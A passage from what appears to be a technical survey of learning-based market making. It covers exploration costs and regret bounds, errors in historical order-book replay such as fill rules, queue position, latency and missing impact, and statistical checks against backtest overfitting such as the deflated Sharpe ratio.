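The models also assume the market maker can close every position immediately and at no cost, so they leave out inventory risk. *Logarithmic regret in the ergodic Avellaneda–Stoikov market making model* (Cao, Šiška and colleagues, 2024) includes this risk. The market maker knows everything in the Avellaneda–Stoikov model except k, which measures how quickly orders drop off as a quote moves away from the mid-price. Its regret grows no faster than the square of ln T, which is about 190 for T = 1,000,000.

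The total loss grows this slowly because the learner gets information from every customer order, whatever quote is in place, so it doesn't have to post bad quotes on purpose. After N orders, its error in k is about 1/√N. Profit is nearly flat around the best quote, so a small error costs an amount proportional to its square, or about 1/N. Adding up these losses, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, gives roughly ln T, and allowing for unlucky samples adds the second logarithm. This result holds only if the model is right and k stays constant.

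Cao and colleagues also explain what a firm can learn without trading. It can watch prices and count market orders, and a small firm would hardly change how often those orders arrive. Past order-book data give a first estimate of k, but that estimate may fail once the firm starts quoting, because other market makers react. The firm has to use real money to learn the rest, quoting to get accurate information about its own fills and sending orders to measure its market impact from how prices respond.

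### Why a changing market requires continued exploration

The best fixed pair of quotes is a weak benchmark if the right quotes in March are wrong in April. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, compare the learner with an oracle that always takes whichever of K actions is best at that moment. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. At each step, Besbes and colleagues take the largest change in any action's expected reward, and the sum of these changes over all T rounds may not exceed a variation budget V. They prove that every learner's worst-case regret is at least

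C·(K·V)^(1/3)·T^(2/3)

where C is a constant. In a stable market, known methods achieve order √T.

The proof divides the T rounds into batches of length D. In each batch, one randomly chosen action is better than the others by ε, and the learner can't tell which from earlier batches. If ε is about 1/√D, the batch ends before the learner can reliably find the good action, so it loses about ε a round, or T/√D in total. There are T/D batches, and each change uses up ε of the budget V, so V is about T/D^(3/2). D is therefore about (T/V)^(2/3), and the total loss is about V^(1/3)·T^(2/3). With a million rounds and V = 1, the good action changes every 10,000 rounds, its advantage is 0.01, and the learner loses around 10,000. The loss grows in proportion to T if V does.

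A learner in a stable market can test an action less and less once it looks poor. If the market changes, the action may have improved since the last test, and when feedback comes only from trading with real money, the learner has to try the action again to find out. A learner that explores too little can keep using an outdated quote or, alongside other learners, settle on high prices.

The firm must also decide how much of the past the learner uses. Including older results averages out noise, but some of them come from conditions that no longer hold. If the learner uses only recent results, its estimates are current but noisy, so it needs more tests. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, show that restarting periodically, using only a recent window of results, and giving older results less weight can each achieve the best possible order of regret. They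 also provide versions for rewards with frequent extreme values. None of these methods avoids the regret implied by Besbes and colleagues' bound, and the firm has to choose how quickly to drop or discount old results before it knows how quickly the market will change.

### The economics of price experiments

Economists studied market makers who lose money to learn long before machine learning became common in trading. In *Price Experimentation and Security Market Structure*, Leach and Madhavan (1993) considered specialists, whom the New York Stock Exchange appointed as the sole market maker for each stock. A specialist may set prices that lose money to attract more informative orders, which reveal the asset's value sooner.

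Competing dealers have less reason to experiment because they can learn from one another's experiments. Suppose an experiment loses $100 and the resulting knowledge is worth $400 in later profits. A specialist gains $300. If five dealers all see the result and share the later business equally, the dealer who ran the experiment gets back only $80 and loses $20, so each dealer would prefer that another go first. Leach and Madhavan conclude that a specialist may keep a market open where competition would fail, though with wider spreads. Their analysis of trading data is only exploratory, so the argument rests mainly on the model.

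Das and Magdon-Ismail (2008), in *Adapting to a Market Shock*, worked out how a sole market maker should quote after a shock gives an asset a new, unknown value. Each arriving trader has a noisy estimate of the value and buys, sells or does nothing. The market maker updates its own estimate from that choice alone. Das and Magdon-Ismail compared three market makers in more than 10,000 simulated markets. The first set prices to break even on every trade, as perfect competition would require, the second maximised its profit on the next trade, and the third maximised the discounted sum of all its profits.

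When the market maker's uncertainty was three times that of the traders, the far-sighted market maker began with the narrowest spread, narrower even than the break-even market maker's. It lost money on the early trades but learned the value fastest and then earned more than it had lost, even though it was quite impatient, valuing a profit ten trades away at only 35 per cent of an immediate one. It quoted the narrowest spread whenever its uncertainty was more than about 1.5 times that of the traders.

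In this model, narrow quotes provide information because they lead more traders to reveal which side of the price they are on. Wide quotes provide it in Maran and Restelli's model, where a trader's valuation becomes visible if the trader goes unfilled. Whether to experiment with narrow or wide quotes therefore depends on what the exchange displays.

Das and Magdon-Ismail's market maker can recover its losses by charging a wider spread later only because it has no competitors. A firm with a learned policy on a public exchange is usually more like one of the five dealers. Public prices soon reflect what it learns about an asset's value, but what it learns about its own fills and market impact is harder for others to copy, so it has more reason to spend money learning about those.

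### How many fills a comparison takes

Suppose a firm wants to know whether one quote earns 0.1 tick more per fill than another, and the profit per fill has a standard deviation of 5 ticks. It uses a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The number of fills it needs for each quote is

2·(1.96 + 0.84)²·5²/0.1² ≈ 39,200

If each quote fills 2,000 times a day, the test takes about 20 trading days, during which the market may change. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many fills. The formula assumes that fills are independent. If they come in groups of 20 that all gain or lose on the same price move, the firm may need 784,000 fills per quote, or more than a year and a half of trading. The firm should also compare profit per hour, because a quote that earns 0.9 tick per fill makes more money than one that earns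 1.0 if it fills twice as often.

Using the worse quote for 39,200 fills costs 3,920 ticks on average. With 100 shares per fill and a tick of one cent, that is $3,920, which a trading firm might be willing to pay. But the firm could lose much more during the test. If the program holds 20,000 shares when the price drops 50 cents, the firm loses $10,000 at once. That loss might not count as regret, since the better quote could have led to the same position.

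### Rare large losses

A learner can reduce the average cost by using the better-looking quote more often as results come in. Theorists call this repeated choice a multi-armed bandit problem, after slot machines with unknown payouts. In standard versions with a few fixed actions, the best algorithms' expected regret grows only as ln T.

*The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) shows that algorithms optimised for this average can still have very large regret. In many standard settings, the probability that regret exceeds x falls only about as fast as 1/x, so a regret ten times as large is only about ten times less likely. The most likely cause of a very large regret is a run of bad early results from the best action. The algorithm then rarely tries that action again, so it takes a very long time to discover the mistake. For the two quotes above, with normally distributed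 profits, σ = 5 ticks and d = 0.1 ticks, the long-run formula (2σ²/d)·ln T gives a typical regret of about 6,900 ticks over a million fills. A learner that abandons the better quote early could have a regret of almost 100,000 ticks.

Wrong assumptions make this worse. If the best action's rewards vary more than the algorithm is designed for, or successive rewards are correlated, expected regret can grow almost in proportion to T. Both conditions are likely in trading. Fan and Glynn's remedy is more exploration. Doubling it makes the probability fall roughly as 1/x² instead of 1/x, but also roughly doubles the usual cost of learning. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) extended the analysis to much broader classes of rewards, including ones with frequent extreme values. Panda and Agrawal found that two common classes fail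 the condition behind the 1/x result, so the danger may be smaller there, depending on the rewards.

A firm may also run out of money or patience before the learner recovers. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) stops the learner for good once its losses reach a fixed budget, and proves that no policy can then guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T. Suppose a firm has a budget of $10, and the best action wins $1 with probability 0.55 and otherwise loses $1. If the firm always takes that action, its chance of ruin is (0.45/0.55)^10, or 13.4 per cent. If it first tries once an action that wins with probability 0.45, the chance rises to 14.0 per cent. That trial costs 20 cents in expected profit on the trade. But if the firm would otherwise go on to make a million trades at an average profit of 10 cents, the extra risk of ruin costs it about $540.

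### Conservative exploration

Conservative exploration limits losses by comparing the learner with an existing policy, the baseline. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) require that, with high probability, the learner's cumulative expected reward is at least a share 1 − α of the baseline's at all times. Suppose the baseline earns $100 an hour and α is 10 per cent. Each hour on the baseline adds $10 to a budget for experiments. An hour with a new policy that might earn nothing could use up $90 of that budget, so the firm must first run the baseline for nine hours. The learner follows a standard bandit algorithm whenever a cautious estimate of the budget allows it, and otherwise runs the baseline.

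The extra regret is of order K·L/(α·μ₀), where K is the number of alternatives, μ₀ is the baseline's average reward and L grows slowly with time. Wu and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. For a market maker with no inventory, withdrawing all quotes is a safe baseline, but it earns nothing, so μ₀ = 0. The budget then never grows, and the learner can never run a trial that might lose money.

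This guarantee covers expected rewards, not the noise in actual profits. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2020) gives a stronger guarantee that covers the rewards the learner actually receives and holds with certainty. Before each trial, the algorithm checks that the constraint would still hold if the trial gave the worst possible reward. In the paper's model that reward is zero, and the baseline always gives a known positive reward. Both assumptions can fail in trading. If an hour with the new policy could lose $5,000, the firm in the example would need 509 hours on the baseline instead of nine. If the possible loss has no known limit, no number of hours on the baseline would be enough.

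A cumulative guarantee can hold even if the firm loses a large amount in one day. After 250 days at $1,000 a day, the firm has earned $250,000. With α at 10 per cent, the constraint requires total earnings of at least $225,900 by the end of day 251, so the learner could lose $24,100 that day without breaking it. The permitted loss grows the longer the baseline has done well. A firm that cannot tolerate such a loss needs a separate limit on positions or daily losses.

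The baseline can also stop making money. Wu and colleagues assume that its average reward is fixed, even in the version of their method that has to estimate it. Suppose the market changes and the baseline starts to lose $1,000 a day, but the program still records a gain of $1,000. Whenever the budget runs low, the program returns to the baseline to rebuild the budget. On each of those days, the recorded budget rises by $100 while the firm's account falls by $1,000.

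## Tests on replayed historical orders

A historical replay runs a policy against a recording of past orders, so a firm can repeat the test thousands of times without losing money on bad trades. Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019) describe it in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* as by far the most common way to test a strategy. Most of the market-making research in Zimmer and Costa's literature search also used historical data. But the researcher has to infer which of the policy's orders would have filled, and a mistake can make a losing policy look profitable.

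### How a replay works

Balch and colleagues built their replay from three programs. One acts as the exchange, keeping the order book and matching orders. Another submits the recorded orders, and the third is the strategy under test. Some orders are already waiting when the recording starts, so the replay first fills the book from a snapshot. It then sends each recorded order or cancellation to the exchange at its recorded time. If the strategy sends an order, the exchange processes it, and the next recorded event follows unchanged.

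A market order is easy to handle because it trades at once against the displayed orders, but a waiting limit order is harder. Balch and colleagues used a recording that lists each trade as the execution of an order. Their replay reproduces the trade by cancelling all or part of the matching order, so the recorded seller never arrives to fill the strategy's waiting buy order instead. This didn't affect their experiment, which used only market orders, but a test of a market maker needs a rule for inferring when its limit orders would have filled.

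The simplest replay rule fills an order as soon as anybody trades at its price. Suppose the best bid is 99.99 and the best offer is 100.00, and the policy bids for 100 shares at 99.99, behind 5,000 shares already in the queue. Traders sell 3,000 shares at 99.99, and then the bid and offer both rise by a cent. The replay records a purchase at 99.99 and, with the mid-price now at 100.005, a profit of $1.50. On the real exchange, the policy would have bought nothing, because 2,000 shares would still have been ahead of its order.

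Now suppose traders sell 5,500 shares. This time the order really fills, but the selling uses up the bids at 99.99 and the price drops by a cent. The mid-price is now 99.985, so the policy has lost 50 cents. If the two cases are equally common, the replay records an average profit of 50 cents an order, while the real average is a loss of 25 cents.

The price doesn't always move when a queue runs out. Lu and Abergel (2018), in *Order-book modelling and market making strategies*, studied two months of trading in futures on the Euro Stoxx 50 share index. When a market order took the last orders at the best price, the price moved in 84.3 per cent of cases, and in the rest new orders restored the old price. When a cancellation emptied the queue, the price moved in only 27.0 per cent of cases. Because market orders fill the last orders in a queue, those orders are especially exposed to adverse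 selection.

### How fill rules change the profit

In *The Negative Drift of a Limit Order Fill*, DeLise (2024) measured this effect in ten-year US Treasury note futures. The orders ran in a simulator from the software firm Trading Technologies. The simulator gives each order an imaginary place in the live queue and fills it as real trades use up the volume ahead. In any one second, the price had a 1.73 per cent chance of rising by a tick and the same chance of falling by one. Orders filled in 99 per cent of the seconds when the price moved against them, but in only 1.8 per cent of other seconds.

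For a buy order that waits through 10,000 such seconds, these rates imply about 171 fills as the price falls and 177 at other times, including only three as the price rises. On average, the price falls by almost half a tick with each fill. DeLise measured 0.45 of a tick, which cancels most of the half-tick that a trader gains by buying at the bid instead of the mid-price. About a third of the orders never filled because the price moved away from them, and these were the orders that would have made money.

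DeLise then took another day's recording and applied three fill rules to the same simple strategy, which quoted one contract at the best prices.

| Fill rule | Orders | Fills | Share filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first market order always fills the quote | 13,935 | 11,859 | 85% |
| A market order fills the quote after a random wait | 3,785 | 1,134 | 30% |
| A price move through the quote always fills it; otherwise fills are random | 3,459 | 2,259 | 65% |
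| Trading Technologies simulator | 3,305 | 1,985 | 60% |

When the first market order always filled the quote, the strategy had six times as many fills as in the simulator and a profit on a completely different scale. The random-wait rule produced too few fills and still overstated the strategy's profit, because it left out the link between fills and price moves. A replay therefore has to match which quotes fill as well as how many. The rule that included adverse price moves came closest to the simulator's profit. However, DeLise had set that rule's random fill rate from the simulator's results on the same day, so the two were partly bound to agree. The simulator also relies on assumed queue positions, which only trials with real money can check.

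Lalor and Swishchuk (2024), in *Market Simulation under Adverse Selection*, used the same simulator to count adverse fills, where the next change in the price goes against the new position. They ran a simple strategy for one day in each of four futures markets:

| Futures contract | Fills | Adverse fills | Share adverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 941 | 767 | 82% |
| Nasdaq 100 | 1,929 | 1,269 | 66% |
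| Crude oil | 625 | 518 | 83% |
| Ten-year Treasury notes | 224 | 199 | 89% |

They also tested a textbook market-making strategy on recorded prices in two ways. In the usual version, the quotes are filled by randomly generated market orders that are unrelated to the recorded price moves. In their own version, a quote always fills when the price moves through it, and other market orders fill it only 20 per cent of the time. On crude oil, over 330 two-minute runs, the strategy did reasonably well in the usual version and much worse in theirs.

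Lalor and Swishchuk chose the 20 per cent fill rate to give a realistic mixture of fills in crude oil, where 83 per cent were adverse. In Treasury futures, the same rate produced 821 adverse fills and 3,959 others, almost the reverse of the simulator's results. They attribute this to the much longer queues in that market. Researchers therefore can't reuse one market's fill rate in another. Their version may also be too harsh on a fast trader, who can sometimes cancel an order before the price reaches it.

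### Queue position, hidden orders and delay

To apply a better fill rule, the replay has to track how many shares are ahead of the policy's order. Many recordings give only the total volume at each price. If the total falls from 5,000 to 4,000 without a trade, somebody has cancelled 1,000 shares, but those shares may have been ahead of the policy's order or behind it. *Fragmentation, Price Formation, and Cross-Impact in Bitcoin Markets* (2021) notes that an order's position in the queue becomes harder to know the longer the order waits, and recommends data that list every order separately.

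Even those data leave out hidden orders, which wait at the exchange without appearing in the public book. They typically appear in a recording only when they trade. If a policy sells with a market order, the replay fills it at the best displayed bid, although a hidden buyer might have paid more. Missing hidden orders can also favour the policy by crediting it with purchases it would not have made. For example, a hidden bid at 100.00 would take a seller's shares before they reached the policy's displayed bid at 99.99.

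A replay that ignores latency produces errors even when its order book is complete. Suppose a policy sees the price start to fall and cancels its bid at 99.99. In the replay the bid disappears at once, but on a real exchange sellers can still trade against it until the cancellation arrives. The replay therefore leaves out some of the policy's worst fills.

*Zero-shot adaptation to order book dynamics* (2026) included measured delays in a replay of trading in Bitcoin against the digital currency Tether. In about 50,000 observations, an order took a median of 571 milliseconds to reach the exchange, and the response took another 428 milliseconds. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Latency and Inventory Risk in Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier training environments assumed no delay. They added random delays of 30 to 80 milliseconds to a replay of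 Chinese stock-index contracts. But their recording has only one observation every 500 milliseconds, too few to show most of what might change during such a short delay.

### Missing impact

Balch and colleagues used their replay to show how a large order affects the price. In each of 100 runs, they bought twice the number of shares on offer at the best price, and they did the same with 100 sales. The mid-price moved at once, then drifted back towards its recorded path because the recorded traders kept sending the same orders. After sales, it returned completely. When they sent a large order into a simulated market whose traders could respond, the price settled at a new level.

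Balch and colleagues don't claim to know which result is more realistic, because nobody can watch the same market with and without an order. They note that the lasting change fits existing models of impact better. If those models are right, a policy trained on the replay can learn that its trades move the price only briefly, and will then trade too much.

*Interpretable ML for High-Frequency Execution* (2023) disputes the claim, often made by researchers, that their orders are too small to matter. Suppose traders are bidding for 200 shares and offering 200 at the best prices, and a policy adds a bid for 100. Bids now total 300 shares, and traders who treat such an imbalance as a sign that the price will rise may stop selling. That makes the new bid less likely to fill, but the replay does not include this effect. Testing with tiny orders helps little if the firm later trades in larger ones.

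The problem remains in current work. *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (2026) replays recorded order books and states that it doesn't model how other traders would adjust. *Exact conditional simulation of Point processes* (2026) takes a record that already includes a trader's own orders, simulates what the queue might have looked like without them, and uses the difference to estimate their impact. The method depends on a model of how orders arrive, and the paper demonstrates it on a simulated queue. Other researchers replace the recording with generated orders that react to the policy, as Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi do in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026).

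### Early replay studies

In their 2018 study, whose HSBC results appeared earlier, Spooner and Savani replayed eight months of trading in ten stocks. Their data included every trade and the total volume at each of the five best prices on each side. They assumed that cancellations were spread evenly through the queue, so with 3,000 shares ahead of the agent's order and 1,000 behind it, a cancellation would come from ahead 75 per cent of the time. They also assumed that the agent's orders did not affect the market, since they were small compared with total trading, and left fees and delay to future work.

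Their final agent combined the discounted reward with a more detailed description of the market. It made money on average in seven of the ten shares, broke even in one, and lost money in ING and Nokia. In HSBC it gained about 154,000 average spreads a day, with a standard deviation of 130,000. It held only 104 HSBC shares on average, so large bets on the price probably don't explain the gain. But an agent with little inventory depends heavily on its fills, and the fills in the replay had to be inferred.

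The study also contains evidence that a strategy's profit can disappear in a more detailed replay. In 2013, Abernethy and Kale published a market-making algorithm that was profitable in their simulation for every share and date they tried. Spooner and Savani adapted it, and in their replay it lost money on average in eight of the ten shares. They suggest that the original simulation was less realistic because it didn't track the order book as closely. The two studies also used different data, so the comparison doesn't establish what caused the losses.

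Zhong, Bergstrom and Ward (2020), in *Data-Driven Market-Making via Model-Free Learning*, worked with a trading firm on a policy for trading a futures contract listed in Chicago. The policy was a table that specified whether to have one order at the best bid, one at the best offer, both or neither. They grouped market conditions, inventory and profits into only 200 states and let the policy act once a second.

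For training, the researchers assumed that the firm's order was always at the back of the queue, so in each one-second step it filled only if that second's market orders covered the whole queue. They expected this to understate profit by undercounting fills. That is likely if the missing fills would have made money, but the price would have moved against the firm after some of them. This matters because the policy learned to place buy orders when selling was heavy, which is when buy orders fill most easily and the price is most likely to keep falling.

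The researchers didn't know the strategy behind the firm's recorded trades, so they couldn't use off-policy evaluation. Instead, they used the firm's own backtesting program, assuming that the firm was too small to influence other traders. On one month of held-out data, the policy had a Sharpe ratio above 3 and earned more than the firm's existing strategy. The firm wanted to put it into production, but the profits were uneven, with several losing days in a row and then one large gain. A month contains few such gains, so the result could depend heavily on one or two days.

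### Jumping to a matching moment

A replay normally fits a policy's action into the recording in one of two ways. It can insert the action before the next recorded event, which assumes that the action doesn't affect later events. Or it can replace that event with the action, which is accurate if the two are the same but otherwise relies on the same assumption. *Consistent Time Travel for Realistic Interactions with Historical Data* (Ragel and Challet, 2024) proposes a third way, in which the replay jumps to another moment when the market was in a similar state and somebody actually took the same action, then continues from there.

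Let X(t) be the state of the order book at event t, and let X̃(t+1) be its state after the policy's action. The replay looks for a moment t′ that meets two conditions:

X(t′) = X(t) and X(t′+1) = X̃(t+1)

The book must match before the action and again after it. If the recorded next state already matches, no jump is necessary.

Exact matches are extremely rare, so Ragel and Challet describe the book only by its spread and by whether the shares wanted at the best prices outnumber, equal, or fall short of those offered. They also match the type of event but ignore its size. Suppose more shares are wanted than offered, the spread is one cent, and the policy adds a bid at the best price, but the next event in the recording is a cancelled sell order. The replay searches the same day for moments with the same imbalance and spread where somebody added to the best bid within the next 20 events. It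 picks one at random, leaving out those within ten events of the present. If none has the same spread, it accepts the one with the closest spread, up to 30 euro cents away. If that fails too, it carries on through the recording.

Ragel and Challet tested the method on four days of trading in shares of the French oil company Total in January 2016, with about 200,000 events a day. Their market maker could quote at the best or second-best price on each side, or sell off its inventory. For each day, they trained 48 agents on ordinary replay and 48 on replay with jumps, then tested all 96 on the other three days, both with and without jumps.

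| Training | Testing | Average gain per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps | Jumps | 13.2 |
| Ordinary replay | Jumps | 11.7 |
| Ordinary replay | Ordinary replay | 7.6 |
| Jumps | Ordinary replay | 6.1 |

Each kind of agent did better than the other in the environment it had trained in, so the agents had learned different things. Ragel and Challet conclude that ordinary replay may make market making look harder for a learning program than it is, but the table gives limited support for this. Changing the training method changed the average gain by 1.5, whereas agents trained on ordinary replay gained 4.1 more when they were tested with jumps. Most of the improvement therefore came from an easier test, and without real fills to compare it with, nobody can tell whether that test was more accurate.

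Jumps break causality, since the policy may trade at three in the afternoon and then be moved to eleven in the morning. Ragel and Challet accept this in order to get a consistent response to each action. They argue that every continuation really happened, so the method is sound if the description of the book captures the relevant history. A researcher could allow only forward jumps but would soon run out of data.

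Two features are unlikely to describe the order book well enough. A book with 1,000 shares wanted and 900 offered is treated the same as one with 10,000 wanted and 100 offered. A quiet moment can also match one in the middle of a sell-off. If an agent holding 1,000 shares jumps from the sell-off to the quiet moment, it escapes the rest of the fall, and the test misses the kind of large loss that matters most to a market maker. Ragel and Challet suggest adding the last few events to the description, which would help but would leave fewer matches.

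Jumps don't correct the fill errors either. The study ignores queue priority and gives the agent part of each trade, in proportion to its share of the volume at that price. In the example with 5,000 shares ahead and 3,000 traded, the agent would buy about 59 of its 100 shares, when in reality it would buy none.

### Adding impact to the costs

A simpler correction keeps the recorded prices and charges the policy for its estimated impact. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (Abbade and Costa, 2026) compares this with the common practice of charging a flat 0.1 per cent of each trade's value. The study uses daily prices for the companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index, so it covers portfolio trading and has no order book or queue.

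Their impact costs follow a model by Almgren and Chriss. For an order of x shares at price P, with daily volatility σ and average daily volume V, the cost is

ε·x·P + (α/2 + β)·σ·(x/V)·x·P

Here ε is half the spread, set at 0.05 per cent, α measures the lasting effect on the price, which halves every five days, and β measures the temporary effect. If α and β are both 1 and volatility is 2 per cent, an order for 1 per cent of the day's volume costs 0.08 per cent of its value, less than the flat fee. An order for 10 per cent of the volume costs 0.35 per cent, more than three times the fee. Training with the flat fee therefore doesn't teach a program to avoid such large orders.

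Abbade and Costa trained five standard learning algorithms under each kind of cost, in separate environments for ordinary share trading and portfolio optimisation. They also trained four of the five in an environment for margin trading, which allows borrowing and bets on falling prices. The table shows some of the largest changes in tests on data held back from training. PPO, TD3, DDPG and SAC are algorithms.

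| Environment | Algorithm | Measure | Flat fee | Impact costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share trading | PPO | Total return | 34% | 25% |
| Share trading | TD3 | Total return | 24% | 30% |
| Portfolio optimisation | PPO | Total return | 31% | 28% |
| Portfolio optimisation | TD3 | Total return | 26% | 32% |
| Margin trading | DDPG | Sharpe ratio | −2.1 | 0.3 |
| Margin trading | SAC | Sharpe ratio | −0.5 | −1.2 |

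In portfolio optimisation, TD3 went from the worst of the five algorithms to the best. In share trading, PPO had the highest return with the flat fee but fell behind TD3 with impact costs. A firm that tested with the flat fee could therefore choose a different algorithm from a firm that modelled impact.

The policies also traded differently under the two cost models. Before the researchers tuned its settings, TD3 replaced 19 per cent of its share portfolio each day under the flat fee and paid about $200,000 a day in costs. Under impact costs, it replaced 1 per cent a day and paid $8,000. Its return fell only from 22 to 18 per cent and its Sharpe ratio rose slightly, so most of the extra trading had achieved little.

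The change in trading is more convincing than the new rankings. The rankings rest on one backtest per combination of algorithm, cost model and settings, and results from learning algorithms can vary considerably between training runs. Abbade and Costa also trained and tested each policy under the same costs, so their comparison doesn't measure how much a policy trained with the flat fee loses under realistic costs, which a firm would want to know.

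The rankings might change again under another impact model. An order four times as large has four times the impact per share in the Almgren-Chriss version, but only twice the impact per share under the square-root rule, which fits measured impact better. Abbade and Costa's software includes the square-root rule, but they did not compare the algorithms under it.

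## Statistical tests of backtests, and results after launch

Even if a replay filled every order correctly, a firm couldn't be sure whether a policy was good or just lucky. The doubt grows with the number of policies the firm has tried, because it normally keeps the one with the highest score. Several statistical methods allow for this, but they require records that many researchers don't keep.

### The best of many backtests

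A firm that picks the highest of many backtest scores tends to overrate the winner, just as a program overrates the best-looking of ten untried actions. Statisticians call this selection bias. If a worthless strategy's returns are independent from day to day, its annual Sharpe ratio measured over five years has a standard error of about 1/√5, or 0.45. For the best of N independent worthless strategies, the expected Sharpe ratio is that standard error multiplied by

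K(N) = (1 − g)·Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + g·Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e))

Φ⁻¹(x) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability x, g is about 0.577, and e is about 2.718. For 100 strategies, K is 2.53, so the best has an expected Sharpe ratio of about 1.1.

| Worthless strategies tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio, 1 year of data | 5 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
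| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 0.73 |

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2016), in *Backtest overfitting in financial markets*, warn against trying more than 45 variations of a strategy on five years of daily data. They built a program that generates random prices and searches them for the best monthly trading rule, varying the entry day, the holding period, the stop-loss, and whether the rule bets on a rise or a fall. In one example, the winning rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.59 on the prices used for the search and −0.18 on the prices that followed.

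A firm can hold back some data for a final test, but Bailey and colleagues point out that this method assumes the firm runs only one test. If it tries 100 strategies on the held-back data and keeps the best, it has used those data to choose the strategy, and they no longer provide an independent test. In *Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions*, MohammadpourAzari, Zarei and Fazli (2026) used their held-back data more carefully. They used 24 stocks to develop a rule that traded against a set of predictions, then tested it unchanged on 82 other stocks, where it failed to beat holding equal amounts of each. Trading with the predictions failed too, but they label that result exploratory because they ran the test after seeing the first result.

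### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a test that allows for both the number of strategies tried and the shape of the winner's returns. Let S be the winner's daily Sharpe ratio over T days, and let S₀ be the expected best daily ratio among N worthless strategies. The deflated Sharpe ratio is

Φ( (S − S₀)·√(T − 1) / √(1 − a·S + (b − 1)·S²/4) )

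where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The skewness, a, is negative when large losses outweigh large gains, and the kurtosis, b, rises with the frequency of extreme returns and equals 3 for a normal distribution. Despite its name, the result is a level of confidence between 0 and 1.

Suppose a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years, with normally distributed returns. If the firm tried no other strategies, S₀ is zero and the confidence is 99.96 per cent. If the strategy was the best of 100 tried, the confidence drops to 79 per cent. It drops further, to 76 per cent, if the returns have a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10, as a market maker with small gains and occasional large losses might have.

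The deflated Sharpe ratio is a strict test because it compares the winner with the Sharpe ratio that the best of many worthless strategies would be expected to reach by luck, and then also allows for sampling error in the winner's own ratio. A simpler correction would accept this strategy at the usual 5 per cent level, since the best of 100 independent worthless strategies would reach a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 only about 4 per cent of the time.

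The hardest input to obtain is N, the number of versions tried, which *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) notes that analysts and academics rarely report. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) reports 545 trials. With that many trials and only 139 test days, its benchmark was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4.1 a year, and none of its strategies came close. Most of the trials measured things like forecasting accuracy rather than trading profit, so counting them all was a cautious choice.

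Trials can also be near-copies of one another. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, found that the roughly 100 strategies language models proposed per search amounted to only six to eight independent ones. The benchmark for five years of data is 1.13 when N is 100, but about 0.6 when N is seven. For this reason, *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) uses an effective number of independent trials, though the firm has to estimate that number.

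The number of candidates also depends on how the researcher picks the winner. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of four prompts and three memory settings, with each combination run five times. There are 12 candidates if the researcher compares the average of each combination's five runs, but 60 if the researcher keeps the best single run.

*Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026) covers how to estimate the selected strategy's true Sharpe ratio, which the deflated ratio doesn't do. One common approach moves the measured ratio towards the average of all candidates. For example, if true ratios are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, and five years of data give a standard error of 0.45, a measured ratio of 1.5 implies a true ratio of about 0.5.

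### The probability of backtest overfitting

*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2017) gives a method for estimating how often the strategy that wins on one part of the data does poorly on the rest. The firm records the returns of every strategy it tried, all over the same dates. It then cuts the dates into equal blocks, say 16, and chooses eight of them as the search period. It finds the strategy with the best score on those eight and checks whether that strategy ranks below the median on the other eight. It repeats this for all 12,870 ways of choosing eight blocks from 16. The estimated probability of overfitting is the share of cases in which the winner falls below the median.

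If all the strategies are worthless, the winner's later rank is roughly random, so the estimate is around 50 per cent. *Backtesting and Validation*, a teaching chapter, applies a rule that rejects a strategy when the estimate exceeds 5 per cent.

Xu and colleagues note that a low estimate doesn't mean the winner makes money, because the method compares strategies only with one another. If every strategy in the set benefits from the same mistaken fill rule, the winner can rank first in every block and still lose money on a real exchange. A firm can also lower the estimate by adding obviously bad strategies, which pull down the median.

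The method treats the blocks as interchangeable, so it may choose the best strategy on data from 2024 and check it on data from 2020. This makes good use of a short record but gives little evidence of whether the strategy will survive a change that happens only once. If a learned policy was trained on the whole record, none of the blocks is new to it, so the firm has to retrain it for each split or use only data from after its training.

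### Walk-forward tests and purged cross-validation

A walk-forward test keeps the data in chronological order. A firm might train a policy on 2019 to 2021 and test it on 2022, then train on 2020 to 2022 and test on 2023, and so on. This resembles how the firm would use the policy, including regular retraining. The test assumes that each training period is a fair guide to the next test period, and a failed test may show that this assumption is wrong. But the firm gets only one sequence of results, because there is only one history to test on. If it adjusts the policy and runs the whole test again, selection bias returns.

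Cross-validation gets more tests from the same data by holding out each block in turn and training on all the others, including later ones. With financial data, information can leak between neighbouring blocks. Suppose a policy learns to predict returns over the next five trading days and the test block starts on a Monday. The training example from the previous Thursday includes returns from Monday to Thursday of the test block. Purging removes such examples from the training set. An embargo excludes a short stretch after the test block from training, since the effects of test-period events may continue into it.

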